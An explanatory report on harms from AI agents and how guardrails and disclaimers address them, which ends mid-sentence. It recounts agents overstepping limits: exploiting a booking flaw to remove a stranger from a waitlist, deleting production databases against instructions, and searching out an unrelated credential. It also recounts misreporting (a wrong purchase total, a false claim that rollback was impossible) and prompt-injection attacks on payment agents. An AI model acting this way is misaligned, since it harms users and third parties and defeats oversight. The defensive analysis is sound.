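# Technical Guardrails and User Disclaimers for AI Agents: What Each Does About Harm

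## What AI agents, guardrails and disclaimers are

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, often over many steps. The model itself only takes in and produces text, but the agent passes some of that text to other programs as commands, so it can pay a bill, delete a file, send a message or log in to an account. OpenAI's first agent, Operator, released in January 2025, used a web browser to order groceries, reserve restaurant tables and book flights. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes a shift from "copilots", which produce content on request, to "autopilots", which act on the user's behalf. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government regulator, finds no consensus on a definition, but says that agents commonly plan, decide and act with some independence, over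 several steps, towards a goal the user has set.

Agents sometimes act wrongly, and the companies behind them respond with guardrails and disclaimers. Guardrails are engineering controls on what the agent does, meant to prevent or limit harm. Disclaimers warn of a risk, deny responsibility for it, or both, which can affect what the user does or who pays for the harm.

### How an agent works

A hypothetical agent that pays household bills can read the user's email and send money from the user's bank account. When the user asks it to pay whatever is due this week, the agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

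The software around the model first assembles a prompt: standing instructions, a list of the available tools, and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a tool call, which is a request for outside software to do something, such as "search the inbox for invoices". If it is a tool call, the software runs it, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The next response may be a call to open an invoice, and the one after that a call to pay it. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user, such as "I paid three bills". One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

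The money has gone by the time the user reads that message, which is the main difference between an agent and a chatbot. A chatbot can also do harm, from false statements to defamation, but Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that the system's passivity limits this harm, because a person still has to interpret the output and act on it. If a chatbot gives the wrong account number for the electricity company, somebody has to copy it into a payment form and may notice the mistake. An agent with access to the bank can make the payment without that person. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same comparison for attacks in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of the field. An attack that produces misleading text in a chat system can lead to unauthorised code execution, leaked data or irreversible actions in an agent.

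How much an agent can do and how freely it chooses are separate matters. IMDA calls the range of actions an agent can take its "action-space", which depends on its tools and permissions. It calls the agent's freedom to choose among those actions "autonomy", which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An agent that follows a fixed procedure but holds the password to every account has little autonomy and a very large action-space.

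### Four routes to harm

The simplest way an agent can cause harm is by making a mistake. The model may call the wrong tool, or call the right tool with the wrong input. For example, a bill-paying agent might miss the decimal point on a scanned invoice for $84.00 and pay $8,400. This can happen without an attack or an unusual request. Over a long task, a small early mistake can also grow as later steps build on it.

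An agent can also exceed its instructions, reaching the user's goal by means the user never agreed to. In August 2026 an Australian man's AI assistant, which was booking fitness classes for him, used a security flaw to book classes months beyond the system's normal limit, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). He then asked it to move him up a waiting list. Nothing in the booking system stopped one customer from cancelling another's place, and the agent removed a stranger from the list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, noted that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it. A year earlier Riedl and Desai had thought it increasingly unlikely that an agent given a harmless goal would find and carry out a plan that overtly hurt someone,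 since developers train models to avoid harm. Their own, milder example of an agent exceeding a user's wishes was a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43. The gym case is a single, small incident, but it is the kind of thing they expected training to prevent.

The third route is prompt injection, in which the agent reads text in a web page, email or file and wrongly treats it as an instruction. This works because the agent's loop puts the user's request and the contents of a stranger's email in the same prompt, and the model does not reliably keep data and instructions apart, even when labels mark some parts as carrying more weight than others. For example, an emailed invoice might say that the supplier has changed banks and that all future payments should go to a new account, and the agent might then pay the attacker. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw of this kind in Microsoft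 365 Copilot, since patched, through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

Last, the user may intend harm. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has broad rights to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The insider has no authority over those logs, but the agent's permissions cover them, so it does both. Models can be trained to refuse harmful requests, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that a model often complies with such requests more readily as an agent than as a chatbot.

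All four routes can end in the same event, such as $500 in the wrong account, but a remedy for one may not work for another. A user who has read "check every payment" may catch the missing decimal point. That advice is useless against a user who is the attacker, and nearly useless against an injection that runs while the user is asleep. A limit on the agent's spending reduces the loss in all these cases.

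### The parties

Several parties are involved with an agent, and one company may fill more than one role. The model developer trains the language model. The provider supplies the agent built on it. A deployer is a business that uses the agent for its own staff or customers, such as an accounting firm that offers bill payment to its clients. The user gives the instructions. The agent acts on a platform, such as a bank's website or a gym's booking system, whose owner may not know that software is using it. Some writers, including Riedl and Desai, use "platform" to mean the deployer instead. A third party is someone the agent affects who has accepted none of its terms, such as a person on the gym's waiting list.

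The interests of these parties can conflict even when the agent works as designed. Riedl and Desai give the case of a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450, and buys it at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user never learns of the cheaper offer. No filter for malicious or mistaken actions would catch this, because nothing went wrong from the deployer's point of view.

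A disclaimer, like other contract terms, generally binds only people who agreed to it, so any disclaimer the gym user accepted from his agent's provider would not bind the stranger, who had agreed to nothing. A guardrail that stopped the agent from cancelling other people's places would still have protected the stranger.

### What counts as a guardrail

The word "guardrail" has a narrow meaning and a very broad one. In the narrow sense, a guardrail filters a model's inputs or outputs and refuses whatever looks unsafe. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) starts from this sense and argues that it misses how harm arises from a sequence of actions and their effects. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) uses the word for technical, procedural and ethical boundaries, which could include a company's ethics policy. IMDA, whose usage falls between the two, lists guardrails alongside access controls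 and human approvals.

A guardrail is an engineering control that blocks, limits, delays, checks or reverses what an agent does. This definition focuses on the agent's actions because they are what matter to someone deciding whether it is safe to deploy. Access controls are guardrails, and so is an approval prompt if the software stops the agent until a person says yes. An ethics policy counts only if somebody turns it into such a control.

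### The three jobs of a disclaimer

Suppose the terms of the bill-paying agent contain this passage: "The agent can make mistakes, so check each payment. We are not responsible for money sent to the wrong account. Do not use the agent for payroll." People would call the whole passage a disclaimer, but the first sentence warns users about mistakes and tells them to check payments, the second denies liability, and the third restricts how the agent may be used.

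A warning such as "Check each payment" can prevent harm only if the user reads it, remembers it and can act on it. IMDA asks for this sort of information as a minimum, so that users know what the agent can do, what data it can access and what they are responsible for.

The sentence about money sent to the wrong account allocates the loss. It can do this even if no user reads it, as long as a court will enforce it. Liability caps, which limit the money a provider can owe, and indemnities, which are promises to pay another party's losses or legal costs, also allocate losses. Businesses that buy agents from outside suppliers negotiate over this allocation too, and IMDA tells them to settle in the contract who owes what. Where gaps remain, they should reconsider whether the deployment is within their risk tolerance.

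The ban on payroll is a rule of use that, like a warning, is meant to change what the user does. A user who runs payroll through the agent anyway has broken the contract, so the provider may close the account or resist a claim.

### Expected loss, and who pays it

A short formula separates these functions:

expected loss = probability of harm × size of the harm

IMDA also assesses risk by the probability and size of harm. More autonomy, harder tasks and exposure to outside data make harm more likely. Access to sensitive data, the power to change records and irreversible actions make it greater.

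Suppose the bill-paying agent makes 10,000 payments a month across all its users, 20 of them go wrong, and the average loss is $300. The probability of harm is 0.2 percent, and the expected loss is $0.60 per payment, or $6,000 a month. If the provider adds a guardrail that lets the agent pay only companies the user has approved, and this stops 15 of the 20 bad payments, the monthly loss falls to $1,500. A different guardrail limits the agent to $100 per payment and leaves larger bills for the user to pay by hand. It barely changes the probability of harm but limits each loss to $100, so the monthly total is at most $2,000. With both guardrails, the total is at most $500.

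Suppose the provider builds neither one, but stops refunding bad payments and adds a clause denying responsibility for them. Twenty payments still go wrong, and users now bear the $6,000 loss.

That figure changes only if the clause changes someone's conduct, and the clause alone doesn't determine whether it rises or falls. Users who know they will bear the loss may look more closely and stop five of the bad payments, which lowers the total to $4,500. The provider, no longer paying refunds, may drop a costly check, and if bad payments then rise to 30, the total is $9,000.

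A contract does not change how an AI agent behaves. Riedl and Desai explain that when a human agent with authority to spend $100 spends $150, the law may make that person pay the $50 difference, and people who know this tend to be careful. Software has no money to lose, so it lacks this reason to be careful. Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling human agents, will work well on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Shifting the loss can therefore improve safety only by changing what a person or company does.

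Expected loss is an average, so it can be the same for very different risks. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $600,000 also comes to $0.60 per payment, but a family would be foolish to treat it like a small chance of losing $300. Some harms, such as a lost place in a class or a leaked medical letter, have no obvious price.

### The hierarchy of hazard controls

*Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US public health agency CDC, describes a long-standing ranking of workplace safety measures, with five levels in order of preference. The right-hand column applies each level to the bill-paying agent.

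| Level | In a workplace | For the bill-paying agent |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate | Stop using the toxic chemical | The agent lists the bills due and has no means of paying them |
| Substitute | Switch to a plant-based ink | A standing order pays a fixed sum to a fixed company |
| Engineer | Barriers, ventilation | The bank connection rejects unapproved payees and sums over $100 |
| Instruct (administrative controls) | Training, rest breaks | A notice tells the user to check each payment |
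| Protect (personal protective equipment) | Gloves, respirators | The user keeps savings in an account the agent cannot reach |

Warnings, like training, are on the fourth level. They rank low because, according to the CDC, the bottom two levels need significant and ongoing effort from workers and supervisors. The best engineering controls need almost no action from users, who cannot tamper with them.

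There is decent evidence for this order. In *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) reviewed 100 studies and found that engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches did, particularly when they worked without any "decision-to-use" by workers. Training did little on its own. Only about a third of the studies were of high quality, and the reviewers could not test for publication bias. The effect sizes can't be applied to software because the studies counted physical injuries, but the reason for the ranking plausibly can, since a measure that works only when somebody remembers it will fail whenever they forget.

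The comparison is weaker in other respects because, unlike a saw blade, agents and attackers can find ways around a control. The gym agent found a gap in the booking system, and an attacker can rewrite a prompt injection until it works. Controls at the engineering level therefore vary widely in strength. Denying an agent permission to pay new companies is close to elimination, while a second model that inspects each payment and blocks suspicious ones will miss some. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) concludes that filtering actions as they happen usually cannot make a poorly scoped agent with broad access safe. The top of the hierarchy probably matters even more for agents than on a factory floor.

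Engineers can also instruct the model itself, for example by writing "never pay an unknown company" into the agent's standing instructions. This is more like a warning sign than an engineered safeguard. IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" such instructions, and prefers limits built into the tools themselves.

Factory training usually goes to the person in danger, whereas an agent's warnings go to its user, and the harm may fall on someone who never saw them. The hierarchy has no level for clauses that shift the loss. If an employer persuaded its workers to sign away their injury claims, the number of injuries would not change.

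## Sorting the possible harms

Someone making an agent safe enough to deploy can start by listing every action it can take. For each action, they ask how large the harm could be, whether anyone could undo it, who would suffer it, and whether anyone could notice it in time. The answers largely determine which actions need a guardrail and which a refund or a clause in the terms can address.

### The running example

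The bill-paying agent now has 10,000 users, each of whom delegates 20 payments a month. These figures are invented, and they replace the earlier, smaller ones. If nothing intervened, one payment in 2,000 would be wrong, at an average loss of $300:

10,000 users × 20 payments = 200,000 payments a month

200,000 ÷ 2,000 = 100 wrong payments a month

100 × $300 = $30,000 a month

That comes to $3 per user, but the average is a poor guide to what the provider should do. If 90 of the wrong payments cost $50 each and the other ten cost $2,550 each, the total would still be $30,000. The provider could refund the 90 smaller payments for $4,500 a month. The ten larger ones make up the remaining $25,500, and any one of them might leave a user unable to pay the rent. The total also leaves out anything the agent can do besides make payments.

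### Listing the actions

The list should cover everything the agent's access allows, which is usually more than its designers had in mind. The bill-paying agent may be meant only to read and pay invoices, but an ordinary email login also lets it send, forward and delete messages, and open the links that reset passwords on other accounts. A bank connection may let it add payees or move savings. The list should include even actions no user would ever request, because an attacker might request them.

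An agent's reading of data counts as an action too. PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026) reports complaints from Meta employees about Muse, the company's personal agent, including that it accessed private apps and made an unauthorized booking.

### Four questions about each action

The size of a harm should be judged by the worst outcome the agent's access permits. A typical electricity bill is $84, but an agent with no spending limit can lose the whole balance. Frequency also matters. A single $2 error is trivial, but if the agent overpaid every bill by $2, its users would lose $400,000 a month.

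Whether anyone can undo an action depends on details outside the agent. An overpaid company will often return the money or credit the account, while a thief will withdraw the money and disappear. Nobody can take back a disclosure. In September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology reviewer, let Muse handle a sale on Facebook Marketplace. Sood (2026) reports in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that the agent agreed a price, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realising that someone was coming. Robb had supplied the address as the pickup location, and Meta was still investigating whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home*, Robb then told the agent to stop sharing his address, but it shared the address again when he tested it with friends.

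The Muse case also shows that an agent can harm someone other than its user. The buyer drove to the building with his wife and daughter and sent a message from outside. The agent, writing as Robb, replied "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out. The buyer had no reason to think he was dealing with software, so no warning to Robb could have helped the buyer. Since terms cannot bind people who never accepted them, a provider that foresees harm to third parties has to prevent it or expect to pay for it.

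To catch a mistake in time, a person needs the relevant information and a chance to act on it. Different people often have different parts of what is needed. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. The shopper knows what they authorised but may be asleep when the payment goes through.

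Here is part of the list for the bill-paying agent:

| Action | Worst harm | Can anyone undo it? | Who suffers? | Who could notice in time? | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an approved company too much | The account balance | Usually | The user | The user, from a bank alert | Limit per payment; refunds below it |
| Pay a new company | The account balance | Often not | The user | Probably nobody | Block it until the user approves the company |
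| Forward an email to an outsider | A leak of private information | No | The user and the people who wrote to them | Nobody | Remove the ability to send email |
| Cancel the standing order for rent | Missed rent | Partly | The user and the landlord | The user, if asked first | Approval prompt |
| Pay a bill a day late | A late fee | Yes | The user | The company | Refund the fee |

Large or irreversible harms should be prevented, most reliably by removing the agent's ability to cause them. If a harm is reversible only for a short time, a delay or an approval prompt gives someone the chance to step in. Small, reversible and rare losses hardly justify a guardrail that annoys every user, so the provider can refund them or allocate them by contract. The provider should state clearly which it will do, because the legal protections for users whose agents make financial mistakes are "murky", according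 to *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026).

OpenAI has sorted actions in a similar way. AARP, the American organisation for older people, reports that ChatGPT's agent asks permission before it makes a purchase or sends an email, and that OpenAI has trained it to refuse bank transfers. This order is sensible, but a model trained to refuse transfers is a weaker safeguard than a login that cannot make them.

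### From a rule on paper to a control

Many of the rules an organisation wants its agent to follow are too vague for software to enforce. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, published in April 2026, proposes a method for deciding how to handle each one. It first separates three things people often confuse. A governance objective is a goal, such as "the agent makes only authorised payments". A technical control is any mechanism that serves the goal, such as a bank login with narrow permissions or a log of every payment. A runtime guardrail is a technical control that allows, denies, delays or changes an action while the agent is running, or passes it to a person.

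In this scheme, a login that cannot add payees would be a technical control but not a runtime guardrail, because the provider sets the login's permissions before the agent starts. The paper adds a fourth category, assurance evidence, for the logs and audits that show whether a control exists and has worked.

The method then rewrites each objective as a tuple, which is simply an ordered list, with seven parts:

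κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

| Part | Meaning | For the rule "pay only approved companies" |
|---|---|---|
| a | Who acts | The agent |
| x | The type of action | Create a payment |
| r | The protected resource or outside effect | The user's bank account |
| φ | The condition | The company is on the user's approved list |
| δ | The decision | Allow if the condition holds, otherwise deny |
| ε | The evidence | A log entry with the payee and the decision |
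| o | The accountable owner | The provider's payments team |

If an engineer cannot fill in φ, the rule is not yet precise enough to program. If o is empty, nobody will be responsible when the control fails.

Next comes a rubric with six criteria for whether software can enforce the rule at run time. Enforcement suits a rule when:

- the harm must be stopped before the action happens;
- the software can see the relevant facts beforehand;
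- the rule is crisp;
- applying it takes little social or ethical judgement;
- mistakes are hard to reverse;
- the log will show clearly what the control did.

The rule "pay only approved companies" does well on all six, but "pay only what the user really owes" does badly on several because no database records whether a plumber finished the job.

The criteria can conflict. Giving out a home address is irreversible, which is a reason to prevent it beforehand, but deciding whether a particular buyer should have the address yet requires judgement. The method defaults to asking a person about ambiguous or high-impact decisions. The designer can also avoid the problem by never giving the agent the address.

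The last two steps assign the rule to a layer and name its evidence and owner. The layers are the objective, the system's design, its runtime checks, and assurance afterwards. The paper's example is a company's purchasing agent. Software can check that a supplier is on the approved list and hold any purchase above €5,000 until a person approves it. But a requirement that supplier rankings be "fair, explainable, and contestable" scores low, so the paper assigns it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits, and human review of exceptions. The shopping agent that passed over a cheaper offer because of a deal with a seller raises the same kind of problem.

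People therefore still have to judge fairness, proportionality and social impact. They also choose the numbers, such as the €5,000, which does not come from any standard, and check that a precise rule still serves the purpose of the vague one. For example, the approved list would allow the $8,400 payment for an $84.00 bill because the money goes to an approved company.

One independent researcher proposed the method and has not tested it on a working agent. The rubric has no weights, and two engineers could score the same rule differently. The method is still useful, mainly because it exposes rules that nobody can enforce.

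### The Operator purchase

Early in 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. According to his column, reprinted in the NZ Herald, he logged Operator in to grocery delivery services so that it could search them, without thinking about the credit cards he had saved there. A few minutes after he walked away from his computer, his card app alerted him to the purchase. Operator had bought eggs for $13.19, plus $18.24 in fees and a tip, and misreported the $31.43 total as $19.68.

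OpenAI had designed Operator to request confirmation before any purchase. The company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake, and that it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". This suggests that the safeguard relied on the model to detect when confirmation was needed. There was no backup control outside the model, such as a grocery account without a saved card, or a payment limit of zero while the agent was only comparing prices.

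The loss was small, and a refund could fix it. But Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a policy report on liability for agents, notes that the same failure might have permitted much larger spending. Because of what the access allowed, the incident belonged with the harms to prevent.

Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, examined OpenAI's terms from January 2026, almost a year after the purchase. The terms require users to "evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness", with human review where appropriate. A user can check a draft email before sending it, but Fowler learned of the purchase only after it had gone through. He seems to have borne the loss himself, since his column mentions no refund.

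### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, telling the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission. On the ninth day, he found that it had deleted his live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

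The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent was wrong and that Lemkin recovered the data himself. The Stack found that Replit's guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. An agent's account of the damage is therefore poor evidence of whether anyone can undo it, so the person sorting the harms should test recovery before deployment.

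The freeze appears to have been only a written instruction to the model. No barrier separated the development database, where the agent could experiment, from the production database, which held the live records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had begun to separate them automatically. He also promised a planning mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making them.

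Treude quotes Replit's terms from 8 August 2025, about three weeks after the deletion. In them, Replit warns that AI-generated code "may be erroneous or incomplete", denies responsibility for the accuracy of content on the service, and requires users to indemnify it for losses it suffers through their use of the platform. Masad nevertheless promised to refund Lemkin "for the trouble", NDTV reports, though Lemkin still lost time and effort. Lemkin had complained publicly to a large audience, and a less prominent customer might not have received the same offer.

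Replit's current guidance, *Shared responsibility model*, makes users responsible for the code the agent generates and advises them to review each sensitive action carefully before approving it. This is good advice, but it would not have saved Lemkin's database, because the agent never asked for his approval.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the event in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its login details. It searched for another credential and found an access token in an unrelated file. It used the token to send one command to Railway, the company that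 hosted the data, which deleted the database in nine seconds.

PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletion. An inventory based on the token's permissions rather than its purpose would have caught the danger. The backups failed for a similar reason. Railway stored them on the same volume as the data, so the command deleted both, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

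Crane wrote this as an angry customer, but Railway's chief executive agreed with his main point, replying that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". The missing controls were a token limited to domains, a confirmation step that the agent could not complete by itself, and a backup stored elsewhere. The agent did have written rules against destructive actions, but it broke them.

Cursor's terms from January 2026, which Treude's study also covers, require users to indemnify its maker against claims over unauthorised use, legal violations or content they submit. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) found that the terms also make the user responsible for evaluating the use of any suggestion. PocketOS had no suggestion to evaluate because the agent just ran the command.

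PocketOS and its customers, the rental firms, bore the immediate loss. When people arrived to collect cars on Saturday, the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data by Monday, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware, but this was too late to prevent Saturday's disruption.

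Railway already had a control that would have helped. Abdelwahab explains on the company's blog that when a person deletes a volume through the dashboard, Railway waits 48 hours before erasing it. Commands sent directly by software used to take effect immediately. Railway extended the delay to them after the incident, so a customer would now have two days to notice the same nine-second command.

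## Limiting what the agent can reach

The PocketOS agent broke its written rules against destructive actions, but it could delete the database only because its access token allowed deletion. Access limits remove such permissions before the agent starts work. They are one of the usual six layers of a guardrail architecture.

### The layers in order

| Layer | Where it sits | Information it has | In the bill-paying agent |
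|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Inside the model, before release | Training examples, and nothing about this user | The model tends to refuse suspicious requests |
| Input checks | Between outside text and the prompt | The text, but not what the agent will do with it | A filter removes an email with hidden instructions |
| Access limits | In logins, sandboxes and bank settings | Which program is asking, and for what | The bank connection cannot add payees |
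| Action checks | Between a tool call and the tool | The exact call, and often the user's request | A rule or a classifier stops a payment ten times the usual bill |
| Human approval | Between a proposed call and its execution | What the user knows, plus what the screen shows | The user confirms a new payee |
| Logging and recovery | After the action | The full record, including the result | The provider traces a payment and asks for it back |

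Qi and colleagues assign similar controls to the stages of an agent's work, with input filters where it takes in information, permission gates and sandboxes where it acts, and logs throughout. These types of control overlap. A spending cap could count as an action check because it is applied to each payment, but it belongs with the access limits because somebody sets it in advance and it applies to every task.

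### Two published layouts

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) starts from the problem that large companies' existing controls for networks, logins, computers and data are separate, and each makes decisions with only part of the information. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to email a customer, but no single control detects when it does one after the other.

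Tallam's design puts every decision in one "reasoning plane", which holds the agent's plan, its history in the session, and the chain of people and agents it is working for. Four other planes carry out the decision. If the reasoning plane approves a payment to the electricity company, the identity plane could issue a login that works only for that payment, and the network plane could open a connection only to the bank. The endpoint plane would check the machine the agent runs on, and the data plane would limit which emails the agent can retrieve. If any plane that has to act before the payment cannot do so, the payment does not go ahead. The system can intervene at seven points, from when the agent forms a plan to when the log is sealed. It can allow, deny, pause, change, defer or roll back an action, pass it to a person, or narrow the agent's permissions.

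Most of this is still a proposal. Tallam built the core of the policy engine, which made each decision in a few millionths of a second and never let a delegated permission grow. Tallam has not yet tested the full system with a live agent, which is the next step. The design also assumes that no attacker controls the reasoning plane, and everything else depends on that plane.

*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a much smaller system, a program that runs on a developer's own computer between the agent and its tools. It intercepts each tool call and checks it against a written policy to determine whether to allow it, deny it or ask the user. It runs the permitted calls and logs the outcome. A policy might let the agent read files in the current project, deny it access to stored passwords and keys, and let it contact only listed internet addresses.

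Aravind tested AgentWall on 14 tool calls and got the expected decision on 13. In the other case, AgentWall blocked a request to delete a temporary folder when it should have prompted the user. The request triggered a rule against deleting the whole disk, because the rule matched every path that began with a slash. A script submitted the calls, so the test involved neither an agent nor an attacker.

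Both layouts place the decision to allow or block an action outside the model and before the action runs. In AgentWall, one program does nearly all the checking, so an agent that gets around it may meet no second barrier. In Tallam's layout, the bank login and the network would each have their own restrictions, but several departments would have to follow instructions from one system. Neither test measured how much harm the layout prevents.

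### Least privilege

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its present task needs. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, measured how well it protects against prompt injection. seL4 is a small operating system kernel, the core program that controls what all other programs can do. On seL4, a program can use a tool only if it holds a "capability", an unforgeable token that names the tool and grants the right to use it. Machine-checked proofs show that the kernel enforces these rights correctly in certain configurations, but they don't cover the one Alhindi's prototype used.

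The test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent everyday tasks, such as paying a bill, in a simulated world and hides an attacker's instructions in the data the agent reads. Attacks succeeded 48 percent of the time when the agent could call every function, and 7 percent of the time when it could call only the functions its task needed.

The limits did not make the model harder to fool. Under attack, it tried 2,095 times to call functions it had no permission to use, and the kernel refused every call. An injected email can change what the model requests, but the software that grants or refuses the request never reads the email, so the email cannot alter the limits. This is also why access limits hold when the model makes a mistake. Alhindi also replaced the model with a script under the attacker's full control, and the limits still stopped 73 percent of the attacks that had worked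 without them.

Every attack that got through used only functions the task needed. In about half of them, the agent paid the attacker with the payment function it needed to pay a bill.

The limits may also have made the agent less useful. Without an attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 68 to 58 percent, although with only 37 tasks this could be chance. The security result is a best case, because Alhindi took the permissions for each task from the benchmark's own solution. A provider has to grant permissions before it knows what the user will ask for, and will probably grant more. The test also used only one model, GPT-4o mini, which is small and now old.

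### Credentials, read-only access and sandboxes

The PocketOS agent found its token in a file. *Insuring Every Action* proposes that the model never hold a credential. The model can only propose an action, and separate software issues a signed, expiring token for that one action. The token also contains a fingerprint of the data behind the decision, and it stops working if those data have changed. An attacker who takes over the model can still propose a payment but can't steal a credential from it.

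Read-only access is a simple form of least privilege. The bill-paying agent needs to read email but not send or delete it, so its login should allow only reading. This protects the mailbox from changes, but the agent can still leak what it reads through another tool. To limit such combinations, Meta's "Rule of Two", a rule of thumb that Alhindi applies, allows an agent at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted text, reaching private data, and changing something or sending information out.

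A team of agents can break this rule even when each agent obeys it. Alhindi built an accounts department of five agents. One read suppliers' emails, and others approved and made payments. A malicious email contained an instruction for any AI assistant reading it to change a supplier's bank account. In 23 of 40 runs, the agents passed this instruction to the coordinating agent, and in 7 of those runs the coordinator changed the account. No money went to the attacker during the test, but the next payment to that supplier would have gone to the wrong account. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a simple program that passed on only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, no part of the instruction reached any agent.

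A sandbox applies the same principle to files and networks. A coding agent may need to run programs that nobody has reviewed, so a file sandbox gives it the project folder and hides the rest of the disk. A network sandbox blocks every address except those on a list. The bill-paying agent needs to reach only the mail server and the bank, and with this restriction it could not send private data to an attacker's website.

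In a dry run, the software lists the tool calls the agent would make without carrying them out. A user who sees "pay $8,400 to the electricity company" on the list can stop the payment. A dry run limits the agent's access only if the software then blocks any call that isn't on the list. Otherwise the agent may do something different in the real run, perhaps because a new email has arrived.

### Payee lists and spending caps

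Permission to make payments does not restrict who receives the money, so a payment agent also needs a list of allowed payees. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) tested such a list by replaying 4,371 attacks against 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in a simulated bank. People had written the attacks for a public contest with cash prizes, in which they tried to talk an AI bank agent into making forbidden payments.

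Where the policy allowed some payees and forbade others, the models on their own made 140 transfers to forbidden payees in 76,842 trials. When a program checked each transfer against the policy, no forbidden transfers went through in 69,297 trials, and 25,370 payments still did. The models' own failure rate was below 0.2 percent, but two of the 790 contest sessions accounted for half of the forbidden transfers, so this average can understate the risk from an attacker who finds a method that works and repeats it. Uchibeke works for APort, which develops this kind of check, but has published the data and scoring code.

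A payee can be on the approved list without being owed the money. One level of the contest had a single approved payee, and 63 percent of the attackers' prompts led all 14 models to pay it. The check correctly let these payments through under its policy, whatever the reason for them.

A spending cap limits how much money an agent can lose in a given period. Without a cap, an agent that goes wrong can empty an $8,000 account in minutes. With a cap of $500 a day, it would need at least 16 days. A user who checks the account once a week would lose at most $3,500 before noticing. The cap works best with bank alerts, because the total loss depends on how soon somebody reacts.

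The cap does not stop wrong payments that fall below it. In the earlier example, the agent made 100 wrong payments a month, 90 of $50 each and ten of $2,550 each. The cap blocks the ten large ones and cuts the monthly loss from $30,000 to $4,500. But if all 100 had been $300, the cap might have blocked none of them, and the loss would still be $30,000. The cap also blocks correct payments above $500, such as most people's rent, which the user would have to make by hand. If one fault affected 10,000 users, the agent could still misdirect $5 million in a day, so the provider also needs a cap on the total.

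Several details determine whether a cap really holds:

- **Where it sits.** *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends placing caps and payee lists as close to the wallet as possible, so that they still apply if the agent's own software misbehaves. For the bill-paying agent, that means at the bank.
- **How it counts.** If the cap resets at midnight, the agent can spend $500 just before and $500 just after. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol, uses rolling totals. It also reserves the money as it approves each request, because otherwise two simultaneous requests for $400 could both pass against the same $500.
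- **Which figure it checks.** The payment system described in *TrustBound* (2026) reads the price from the authenticated checkout itself. It rejects a $200 checkout that arrives with a separate statement that the price is $1.
- **When it checks.** *Agent Contracts* (2026) points out that a budget checked only between calls cannot stop a single call that exceeds it. The software has to compare each payment with the remaining allowance before making it.

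Ordinary bugs can defeat a cap too. An early version of *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for agents, accepted negative amounts when an agent handed part of its allowance to another, so the agent could increase its own allowance. It also let agents keep running after their dollar budget had run out. The next version fixed both bugs.

### Separating instructions from data

Alhindi's invoice program worked because the accounts team needed only four facts from each email. CaMeL applies a similar idea to a much wider range of tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain how it works in *CaMeLoT* (2026). CaMeL uses two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has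 no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it.

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the plumber's latest invoice, and the invoice email contains hidden instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

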